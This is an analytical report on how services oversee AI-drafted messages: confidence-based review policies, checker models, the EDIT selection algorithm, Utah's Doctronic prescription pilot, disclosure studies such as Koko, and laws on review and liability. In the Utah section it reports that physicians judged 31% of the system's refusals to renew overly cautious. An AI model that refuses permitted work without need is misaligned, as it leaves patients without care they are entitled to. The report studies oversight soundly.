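A service can also ask the drafting model how confident it is and have a person review the drafts it is unsure about. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence, and an oversight policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed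 human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

One likely reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence matched its mistakes better. A service that chose between the two on accuracy alone could have a third more reviewing to do. Neither figure shows that confidence is a good guide. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 13% of cases would bring either system to 76% on average. The required shares are higher, probably because the method requires statistical evidence that a system meets the target, so the system's measured average has to be well above 76%.

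A model's confidence is least useful for choosing which messages to check when the model lacks relevant information. If the prompt leaves out a patient's kidney disease, the model may assign high confidence to a dose that would suit most people but could be unsafe for this patient.

A second model can score the draft instead, but it may miss the same errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that the second check's value depends on how often it misses errors the first one missed. Suppose 5% of drafts have an error and the checker catches 80% of errors in a general test. At that rate, 1% of messages would go out with an error. But if most of the errors come from facts missing from the prompt, and the checker reads the same prompt, it might catch only 20%, and 4% of messages would go out with an error.

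An automated checker is most useful when it reads something the drafting model did not, such as the full record. Even then, it may be better at detecting possible problems than at deciding what to do about them. *Building better frontline services* describes Medguard, a British government project that tested an AI system on real general practice records. Across 277 cases reviewed by experts, the system detected all the known prescribing problems and raised false alarms for 17% of patients. But it both found every relevant issue and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases, mainly because it reasoned poorly about the patient's circumstances. A pharmacist could use such a system to decide which drafts to read, but it would be a poor replacement for one.

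Random sampling stops few errors. A service that checks 10% of drafts, with reviewers who catch 40% of the errors they see, stops 4% of the errors. However, random sampling is the only one of these methods that shows what the others miss. A service could require review for dangerous topics, use a score to choose among the remaining drafts, and sample at random from those it would otherwise send unchecked.

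### Predicting which drafts need an edit

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, work out how to choose which responses to check when reviewers have limited time. They mainly want to collect corrections for training better models, but their method could also select messages for review. The "editor", their term for whoever checks a response, can be a person or a stronger AI system.

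A selection policy can make two kinds of error:

- **Type I:** the share of reviewed responses that the editor leaves unchanged.
- **Type II:** the share of skipped responses that needed an edit.

Suppose an editor reviews 40 of a service's 100 messages and changes 24 of them. The other 16 reviews were unnecessary, so the Type I error is 16 of 40, or 40%. If six of the 60 skipped messages needed an edit, the Type II error is 10%.

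The researchers look for the policy with the lowest Type II error that keeps the Type I error below a set tolerance and stays within a budget for the editor's time. They prove that the best policy reviews a response when

**probability of an edit > α + β × cost of reviewing it**

Here α is the minimum edit probability for any response to be checked, and β raises that minimum for responses that take longer to check. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1 per minute, a response that takes one minute to check needs an edit probability above 30%, and one that takes five minutes needs one above 70%. When the editor has time to spare, β is zero and the minimum doesn't depend on checking time.

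A real service doesn't know these probabilities and has to learn them as messages arrive. The difficulty is that it finds out whether a draft needed an edit only if somebody reviews it. The researchers' algorithm, EDIT, works in rounds:

1. A batch of responses arrives, and a small classifier estimates each one's chance of needing an edit.
2. EDIT sets β just high enough for the selected responses to fit the budget.
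3. The editor checks the selected responses. EDIT learns nothing about the others.
4. EDIT raises α if the editor left too many responses unchanged, and lowers it if the editor left few.
5. EDIT adjusts the classifier to fit the editor's latest decisions.

The fourth step uses the formula

**new α = old α + γ × (share left unchanged − tolerance)**

with a minimum of zero, where γ sets the size of the adjustment. In the main experiments γ was 0.1. If the tolerance is 50% and the editor leaves three of four responses unchanged, α rises by 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.50), or 0.025, and the next round is slightly more selective.

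This works without labels for skipped responses because the Type I error depends only on reviewed ones. Over T rounds, the average share left unchanged can exceed the tolerance by at most (1 + γ) ÷ (γ × T), which is 4.4 percentage points after 250 rounds. The guarantee holds even if the messages change over time, but it limits only wasted reviews, so a service that reviewed nothing would also meet it.

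EDIT has no similar guarantee for the Type II error, which matters more for safety. If the classifier gives low scores to drafts with missing warnings, the editor never sees them and the classifier's mistakes go uncorrected. EDIT doesn't send the editor a random sample of low-scoring drafts, so a service that used it would need to add this check.

The researchers tested EDIT on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, to four sets of questions: competition mathematics (MATH-500), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), obscure facts (PopQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). In each test, EDIT received 250 batches of ten answers and could send up to five per batch to the editor. The comparison method prompted Llama to pick the answers that needed correcting.

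| Questions | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers EDIT found | Wrong answers Llama found | EDIT's skipped answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 27% | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47% | 70% | 24% | 28% |
| PopQA | 56% | 41% | 22% | 48% |
| GPQA | 46% | 64% | 31% | 33% |

(The last column is calculated from the paper's counts and pools all the rounds.)

EDIT found more of the wrong answers on all four sets, partly because it generally used more of the budget. Llama was also poor at picking out its own wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the answers it picked were no more likely to be wrong than answers chosen at random. A newer model would probably do better, and Qwen3 32B, the other model tested, beat chance on both sets.

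EDIT still skipped many wrong answers. It did worst on PopQA, where the tolerance for unnecessary reviews was only 17.5%. It used about 770 of its 1,250 available reviews there, and nearly half of the answers it skipped were wrong.

The test was also easier than a live inbox in one respect, because the same answers kept coming up. The researchers drew them from a fixed pool, and each of the 500 mathematics problems appeared about five times on average. The classifier could therefore learn from an answer the editor had checked and recognise it later. A clinic gets some repeated questions, but its staff would not see the same draft five times.

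Nobody edited the answers during these experiments. An answer counted as needing an edit if the benchmark marked it wrong, and a person who checked 200 examples agreed with that label for 96.5% of them. The experiments therefore simulated an editor who, unlike real reviewers, caught every error and never changed a correct answer. In the British tutoring trial, only five of the 926 edits corrected known factual errors, so a classifier trained on those edits would mostly have learned to predict changes of pace and tone. Each error the tutors missed would also have trained it to classify similar drafts as fine.

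Even a perfect prediction of edits would be a poor safety rule, because it doesn't measure how much harm an error could do. The pharmacist in the invented clinic would correct an error in only 0.8% of the medication drafts (2% × 40%). If she made no other changes, more than 99% of her reviews would count as unnecessary. EDIT would therefore skip medication drafts in favour of messages from which reviewers often delete an emoji, even though each medication check costs £3 and prevents £16 of harm on average.

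A safer version would estimate the probability of each kind of error separately, multiply it by d and L for that kind, and add up the results. The service would send the draft to a reviewer if the total exceeded the cost of review. Severe errors are rare, so there will be few examples to train on. A fixed rule that sends every medication question to a pharmacist may therefore work better than a prediction.

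### How long a clean record must be

Suppose a service has reviewed every message and never found a severe error. Whether it can stop depends on how many messages it has checked. If the true rate of severe errors is q, the chance that n independent messages contain none is (1 − q)^n, or about e^(−qn). This falls to 5% when q × n is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

**3 ÷ n**

If reviewers find no severe errors in 250 messages, the rate of severe errors could still be as high as 1.2%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 or higher takes about 30,000 messages if none contains a severe error, and about 47,000 if one does.

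These figures assume that reviewers find every severe error. If they find only a share d of severe errors and record none in n messages, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 ÷ (n × d). At a detection rate of 30%, ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 takes 100,000 messages with no recorded severe errors. Experts could recheck a sample more thoroughly, but few services could afford to have them recheck 30,000 messages.

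The cost rule gives a way to choose the target. Review stops being worthwhile when p falls below the cost of review divided by d × L. Setting the upper bound from the log equal to that value gives

**n = 3 × L ÷ cost of review**

The detection rate cancels out. The clinic would need 75 reviews without a correction for opening hours, 2,000 for medication, and 100,000 for an omission that costs £100,000 when it reaches a patient, assuming the same £3 review. Such a record shows that these reviewers are preventing too little harm to justify their cost, but the drafts may still be unsafe, since reviewers who never notice missing warnings will also produce a log with no corrections.

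The record also applies only to the model that produced it. A service that sends 200 messages a day needs 150 days to collect 30,000. If its supplier replaces the model every three months, each version produces only about 18,000 messages, enough to rule out an error rate of one in 6,000. A better model will probably make fewer errors, but it may make different ones. Changing the prompt or the search system can also lead to different errors.

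A record of past messages may also not apply when the users or their questions change. A record from the summer contains few questions about flu, and a record from one clinic may not apply to another with older patients. People may also ask about more urgent problems once they learn that replies arrive in seconds. If 30,000 messages come from 500 patients who ask about the same medicines each month, the messages are not independent, and one misunderstood condition could affect dozens of them or none.

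A service can also overestimate how well a rule works if it tries many rules on the same record and keeps the one that looks best. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this by choosing the cheapest policy on one set of cases, then testing it unchanged on cases they held back.

### Reducing review in stages

Supervisors seem to have gone from checking every Caddy answer to checking only "when needed", but *Building better frontline services* gives no criteria for when a check is needed, and its wording may overstate the change. Caddy now supports more than 40 Citizens Advice offices, and over 70 others are on a waiting list. If all 250 offices used it, supervisors could hardly check every answer.

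The published results are not enough to justify such a change. Supervisors in the trial approved 80% of the answers, so Caddy would need a reliable way to identify the other fifth. The more recent 90% approval rating from advisers measures whether they like the tool. Clients still have some protection, because an adviser reads the answer before explaining it. dxw warns that users of such assistants need to be able to recognise inaccurate answers, which is harder for a trainee than for an experienced adviser.

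Utah has published a more explicit plan, for prescriptions rather than messages. Under an agreement with the state, an AI system from the company Doctronic asks patients about their health and decides whether to renew an existing prescription. The pilot has three phases, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026):

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
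2. A physician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it.
3. Physicians check a random sample.

Only the first phase involves review before sending. In the other phases, a physician who finds a mistake has to reach a patient who may already have the medicine.

Under the plan, topic and difficulty also determine which messages a person must check. The system can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

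Published accounts of Utah's prescription renewal pilot give different numbers. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* (Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford) gives 250 patients for the first phase and 1,000 for the second. Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals in each category of medicine, followed by a random check of 10%. The state's letter requires "consistent safety" before the second phase but sets no maximum error rate.

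If the lower patient numbers are right, the pilot is too small to rule out rare severe errors. Finding none in the first phase's 250 patients would be compatible with a rate as high as one in 83, and finding none in all 1,250 patients with a rate as high as about one in 400. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, so the first phase would include little more than one patient per drug on average.

The state has reduced review more slowly than one would expect from those numbers. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two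 found the renewal appropriate.

The 97% agreement rate is generous, because a second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved and might have disagreed with some of the approved renewals. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered, so they would have had little chance of noticing if it had failed to ask about a new symptom. The state has started an independent review.

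The system didn't recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, which would save physicians' time. But the first phase tested the system without that change, so the company would need new evidence for the additional approvals.

An early update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. It also included analyses by Doctronic, which rated the disagreements between the system and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Such ratings are more useful than an agreement rate because they partly account for L, but the company was judging its own system. Outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit and that a few hundred ordinary patients would be unlikely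 to reveal.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The state refused, saying a physician was still reviewing every decision. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, oppose any move to autonomous renewals without "independently validated evidence" that they are safe and effective.

Utah has since approved more pilots of this kind, including three that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One company, Nolla Health, will use AI to write first prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

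A draft bill that the state published in November would write the timing of review into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the bill distinguishes systems that wait for a clinician's decision, systems that act first under an approved written protocol, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review". Review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, neither the second nor the third phase of Doctronic's pilot would include meaningful review.

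## Disclosure and responsibility

Utah's draft bill defines when a clinician has reviewed an output, but not whose message the patient receives. Suppose a doctor gets a model-drafted reply about a rash, deletes one sentence and sends the rest under her own name. The model wrote nearly all the words, but she decided that they were right for this patient, and the patient will call her if the rash spreads. In that sense the message is hers, as a letter drafted by a junior colleague would be.

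The comparison is weaker when the words are meant to show that somebody cares. A patient who asks about a dose mainly needs the right dose, but someone who has just described a bereavement may take "that sounds unbearable" as a sign that a person read their message and was moved by it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested messages such as thanks and apologies, some of them labelled as partly written with AI help. Readers thought the labelled messages revealed less about the sender's moral character.

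### Koko

The best-known dispute about disclosing AI drafts reviewed by people concerns Koko, a mental health non-profit where users describe their problems and other users, who are not therapists, reply. Koko also asks people waiting for help to reply to someone else. In October 2022, Koko let helpers request a draft from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and then send, edit or reject it. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the test lasted a few days and involved about 4,000 users and 30,000 AI-assisted messages.

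Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the results on Twitter in January 2023. Recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those that people wrote alone, and response times had halved to less than a minute. But he wrote that the approach failed "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine", and that simulated empathy felt "weird, empty".

Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress, and that those people were upset when they found out. Morris then told Gizmodo that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. He said users had known about the AI because each message it had helped with carried the notice "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". In a public statement, Koko (2023) repeated that recipients saw this notice every time.

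Koko measured ratings and response times, but the emptiness was an impression that Morris and his colleagues had. He reported no drop in ratings after recipients learned about the AI. If every message carried the notice, recipients gave their higher ratings while the disclosure was visible, which is almost the opposite of what the tweet implied. They may not have read it, though, since Morris told Vice for its article *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that reading the notice was optional.

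The measured results are also hard to interpret. Morris reported a p-value below 0.001 but not the size of the difference in ratings. If recipients had rated 30,000 messages of each kind on a scale where ratings typically varied by about one point, a difference of 0.03 points would have been enough to produce that p-value. Helpers also chose when to ask for a draft, so they may have used GPT-3 for posts that were easier to answer.

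Morris thought he could recognise drafts that helpers had barely edited, and he liked them less. His preference would be a good argument for editing if recipients shared it, but he published no comparison of edited and unedited drafts. Recipients could not tell from the notice how much a helper had edited, since "in collaboration" could describe either a draft the helper had rewritten or one sent after a glance.

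Critics also objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without proper consent. Elizabeth Marquis, a user-experience researcher quoted by Vice, pointed out that Morris had mentioned no consent process or ethics review. Luke Stark of Western University in Ontario called it unethical to deceive research participants without good reason. Morris replied that everyone consents when they use the service, that Koko collected no identifying information, and that a university would have treated the test as exempt from full consent rules. No ethics board had approved the test, and universities don't normally let researchers decide that their own studies are exempt.

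Koko's notice is a better defense against the charge of deception than against the charge that it lacked consent. The notice disclosed the AI's role when the message arrived, which was too late for recipients to refuse. Morris said that Koko also introduced its bot when people joined, but Koko's Discord page promised "real people who truly get you", and a new user could reasonably have expected those people to write their own messages. In its title for the case, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, accuses Koko of having "misled research participants", which is too strong if every message carried the notice.

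### Clients who ask whether they are talking to a machine

People can suspect AI even when nobody is using it. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,777 conversations from the Indian crisis hotline whose copilot Pham and colleagues studied. Counsellors held these conversations without AI assistance between May 2024 and March 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify 1,157 conversations (1.5%) in which the client suspected AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

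The hotline introduced its copilot on 8 March 2025, so the last month of conversations overlaps with its launch. The researchers say that none of the conversations involved AI assistance, but they acknowledge that some counsellors may have used AI tools secretly. Some clients may also have been reacting to the hotline's automated welcome messages.

Most of the suspicious clients expressed no clear preference, but 250 said they wanted a human and two said they would prefer AI. Suspicion tended to follow unanswered questions, or replies that were repetitive, impersonal or slow. A busy counsellor with three chats open can produce all of these without AI. Repetition was also the most common complaint about the copilot's drafts, so a counsellor who sends them unedited may raise more suspicion. Some counsellors thought that very fast replies and perfect grammar showed clients that the copilot was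 being used.

When counsellors reassured the client, usually by insisting that they were human, 82% of clients became less suspicious or moved on. When counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering, 48% moved on, and the rest kept asking, grew frustrated or left. The comparison isn't randomised, and counsellors may have avoided the question with clients who were already angry, but it makes sense that people who ask a direct question want an answer.

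In the conversations that Shah and colleagues studied, one counsellor truthfully answered, "I assure you; this is not ai!" A counsellor who has just sent a copilot draft can't honestly say that, but could say, "I'm a person and I'm reading everything you write. I sometimes use software to suggest wording." Nobody has tested whether this reassures clients as well as the simpler denial did.

Being able to edit every draft evidently doesn't make all counsellors feel that the words are theirs. In interviews with Pham and colleagues, 18 of 20 interviewees raised concerns about authenticity, and one said of the drafts, "They're still not my sentences". Only 10.7% of the 56 survey respondents mentioned authenticity, but the questions were open-ended, and such questions tend to undercount concerns that people would confirm if asked. Another 16.1% of responses mentioned clients asking whether the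 counsellor was an AI, and interviewees said counsellors used the copilot less after this happened.

### What disclosure does to ratings

The experiment that most closely resembles sending patients reviewed messages comes from Duke University's health system. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee in late 2023. Each member could rate replies to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote some of the replies. GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians checked for accuracy and edited minimally.

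The researchers varied the text and the label separately, so some people read a physician's reply labelled as AI and others an AI reply labelled as human. On a five-point scale:

- **Text:** people were 0.30 points more satisfied with AI replies than with physicians' replies, and felt 0.43 points more cared for.
- **Label:** people were 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named AI than when it named a human, and 0.09 points less satisfied than when there was no label.

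The effects of text and label appeared to be independent, so they can be added. An AI reply labelled as AI would score about 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply labelled as human, because the AI text raised the score by 0.30 points and the AI label lowered it by 0.13. Overall, 78% of people were satisfied with replies labelled as AI, compared with 82% for replies labelled as human.

These ratings measure how respondents perceived the replies, and a polished reply with a missing warning could have scored well. The respondents were mostly well educated, with a median age of 57, and no real diagnosis depended on the answer. Because the label attributed the reply to AI, the experiment can't show how patients react when they learn that a model wrote a draft and their doctor approved it.

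A follow-up survey, in which 893 of the respondents ranked five possible disclosures, addressed that question more directly. The most popular disclosure, which 33% ranked first, was that the message "was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". This wording presents the doctor as the author, which would be fair if she had rewritten the draft but misleading if she had approved it after ten seconds.

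In most other experiments, labels also lowered trust in the sender. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians described as either using AI or not. Even when the physician used AI only for administration, the average rating was 3.80 instead of 4.00 for empathy and 3.66 instead of 3.88 for trustworthiness.

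Readers' trust seems to depend more on whether text is labelled as AI-assisted than on whether AI was used. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general loss of trust when readers weren't told that AI had altered posts. It also cites an earlier experiment in which labelling wholly human text as AI-assisted lowered trust. A service that looks only at satisfaction scores therefore has a reason not to disclose its use of AI. Cavalier and colleagues argue that it should disclose anyway, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from.

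Not disclosing AI use may become less attractive as more people suspect it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study in which readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written them when there was no disclosure. Disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Readers also found abstracts clearest when the disclosure said that a person had written them and a model had edited them, whereas in pre-send review the model writes and a person edits.

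Choosing AI support may also affect how people experience it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people picked a human or an AI partner for a supportive chat but didn't always get their choice. The AI's advantage in ratings came mainly from people who had chosen AI and got it. The researchers had a language model score the empathy in the AI's replies and concluded that choice had changed how people experienced the replies, not what the AI wrote. Although no person reviewed those replies before participants saw them, a hotline could still ask clients at the start whether they mind their counsellor using AI drafts, and switch the copilot off for those who do.

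### Three laws that give review legal effect

California's AB 3030, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act and a 2025 Illinois law on therapy all treat AI output differently once a person has reviewed it.

| Law | Review that counts | What review changes | Test of its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | A licensed or certified health care provider reads and reviews the message | The message needs no AI disclaimer | None |
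| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Human review or editorial control, with someone holding editorial responsibility | The published text needs no AI label | None |
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed professional reviews and approves the output | The professional may use AI-generated recommendations and treatment plans | None |

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI for messages about a patient's health. An email or letter must open with a prominent disclaimer that AI generated it, and a chat must display one throughout. The patient must also get clear instructions for reaching a person. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

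These requirements don't apply if AI generated the message and a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" it. The law doesn't define that phrase. A provider who reads a draft, misses a wrong dose and sends it has still met the condition, but one who approves a 160-word draft after two seconds probably hasn't, because that is too little time to read it. The inbox's time stamps could show how quickly the provider approved the draft.

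The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) describes an earlier version of the state's law that included a disclaimer for reviewed messages, stating that AI had generated the text and a human had reviewed it. The enacted law has no such disclaimer, so it does not require doctors who approve AI drafts to disclose that AI was involved. A hospital that uses Claude for individual medical recommendations would still have to tell patients under Anthropic's usage policy.

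A careless reviewer can be held responsible in other ways. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a newer bill, AB 1979, explains that physicians must give the care that a reasonably careful physician would give in the same circumstances, whatever tools they use. A board or court could apply that standard to a physician who carelessly approved a message, but normally only after a complaint or an injury.

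California's governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect in January. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), AB 3030's disclosure duty remains in force. The new law also requires health providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still use independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. This requirement could matter for drafts that recommend treatment. A hospital that gave its doctors 15 seconds to review each draft might struggle to show that it had taken such steps, but the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require anyone to measure missed errors.

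Article 50(4) mentions human review, but it requires a label on AI-generated text only when the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a news article or a health agency's advice page. A private reply to a patient or pupil is not published in this sense. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the rule applies.

Under Article 50(4), a publisher can omit the label if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The provision sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested a label for news articles stating that AI had written substantial parts and human editors had reviewed the final version. A publisher that takes editorial responsibility for such an article wouldn't need that label.

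Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, regulates what AI may do in therapy rather than what patients must be told. AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself or communicate therapeutically with clients. It may generate recommendations or treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them, and the professional keeps full responsibility for the system's outputs. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

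It is less clear whether an Illinois therapist may edit and send a comforting message drafted by AI. The client would hear from the therapist, not directly from the AI. However, the Act lets AI assist with administrative and "supplementary" tasks, and its definition of supplementary tasks excludes therapeutic communication, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress. A cautious therapist would avoid such drafts until a regulator or court settles the question.

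The Act also requires written notice and explicit consent before a therapist uses AI for supplementary tasks on a recorded or transcribed session. Accepting general terms of use isn't enough. The Act exempts peer support, so it probably wouldn't have applied to Koko. If it had, Koko's argument that people consent by using the service would have failed.

### Who takes the blame

A named reviewer gives the recipient someone to hold responsible, but that reviewer may have had no real chance to catch the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In Vice's report, the linguist Emily Bender asked whether Koko had pushed accountability onto the community members who chose to use the AI. Those helpers were untrained, and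 some had come to Koko for help themselves.

California's legislature tried to limit this kind of blame in 2026 with a bill, AB 2575. Suppose a system drafts a message telling parents that their child has a stomach virus when the child has ketoacidosis, and a tired doctor approves it. If the family sues the software company, the company might argue that the doctor's failure to correct the draft was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends the company's liability. The bill would have barred that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed an AI system that aids clinical decisions.

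Reviewers could still have been held liable under the bill. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), a company could still have argued that the doctor shared the fault, and malpractice claims against the doctor would have continued as before. The bill would also have stopped employers from punishing care workers solely for overriding the system or relying on it. Both houses passed it, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September, the day he signed AB 1979. A separate law already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

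The nurses' union that sponsored AB 2575 wanted to hold companies accountable for their AI, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. Hospitals and physicians' groups replied, in a letter published by the California Hospital Association, that clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, the association's page on the bill, adds that hospitals could not have acted against a worker who overrode the system, even when a patient was harmed. That overstates the ban, since the final text preserved workers' duty to meet the standard of care and banned only action taken solely because a worker had overridden or relied on the system.

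There is good evidence that reviewers often miss errors. Physicians in MedStar's simulation, for example, overlooked most of the serious ones. Mia Bonta, the legislator who wrote AB 1979, cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. This evidence supports the claim that a reviewer can fail without being unusually careless, but it doesn't show how often courts or employers blame reviewers for such failures. Measuring that would require records of lawsuits and disciplinary cases.

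The counterargument is that people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. A laboratory study published in 2000 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this directly, though it used a computer simulation and predates language models by two decades. People made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. MedStar's physicians had no real patients to answer to, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

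Under Lijo's model of checking, both sides could be right. In the earlier example, 10% of drafts had errors, a missed error wasted ten hours, and about 12 minutes of checking per draft was worthwhile. If a missed error causes the reviewer only 30 minutes of trouble, checking isn't worth their time at all, so holding them responsible can give them a reason to check. But if the employer allows one minute per draft, the reviewer will find 18% of the errors instead of 92%, however much blame they face.

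Holding reviewers responsible works best when they have the time and information to check each message. A doctor who ignores an open patient record should answer for that. If the hospital set a quota that left no time to open the record, it should share the blame. So should the company that built the software, if the software hid the relevant note. The log can help establish which of these happened if it records how many drafts were waiting and what the reviewer could see, as well as who pressed send.
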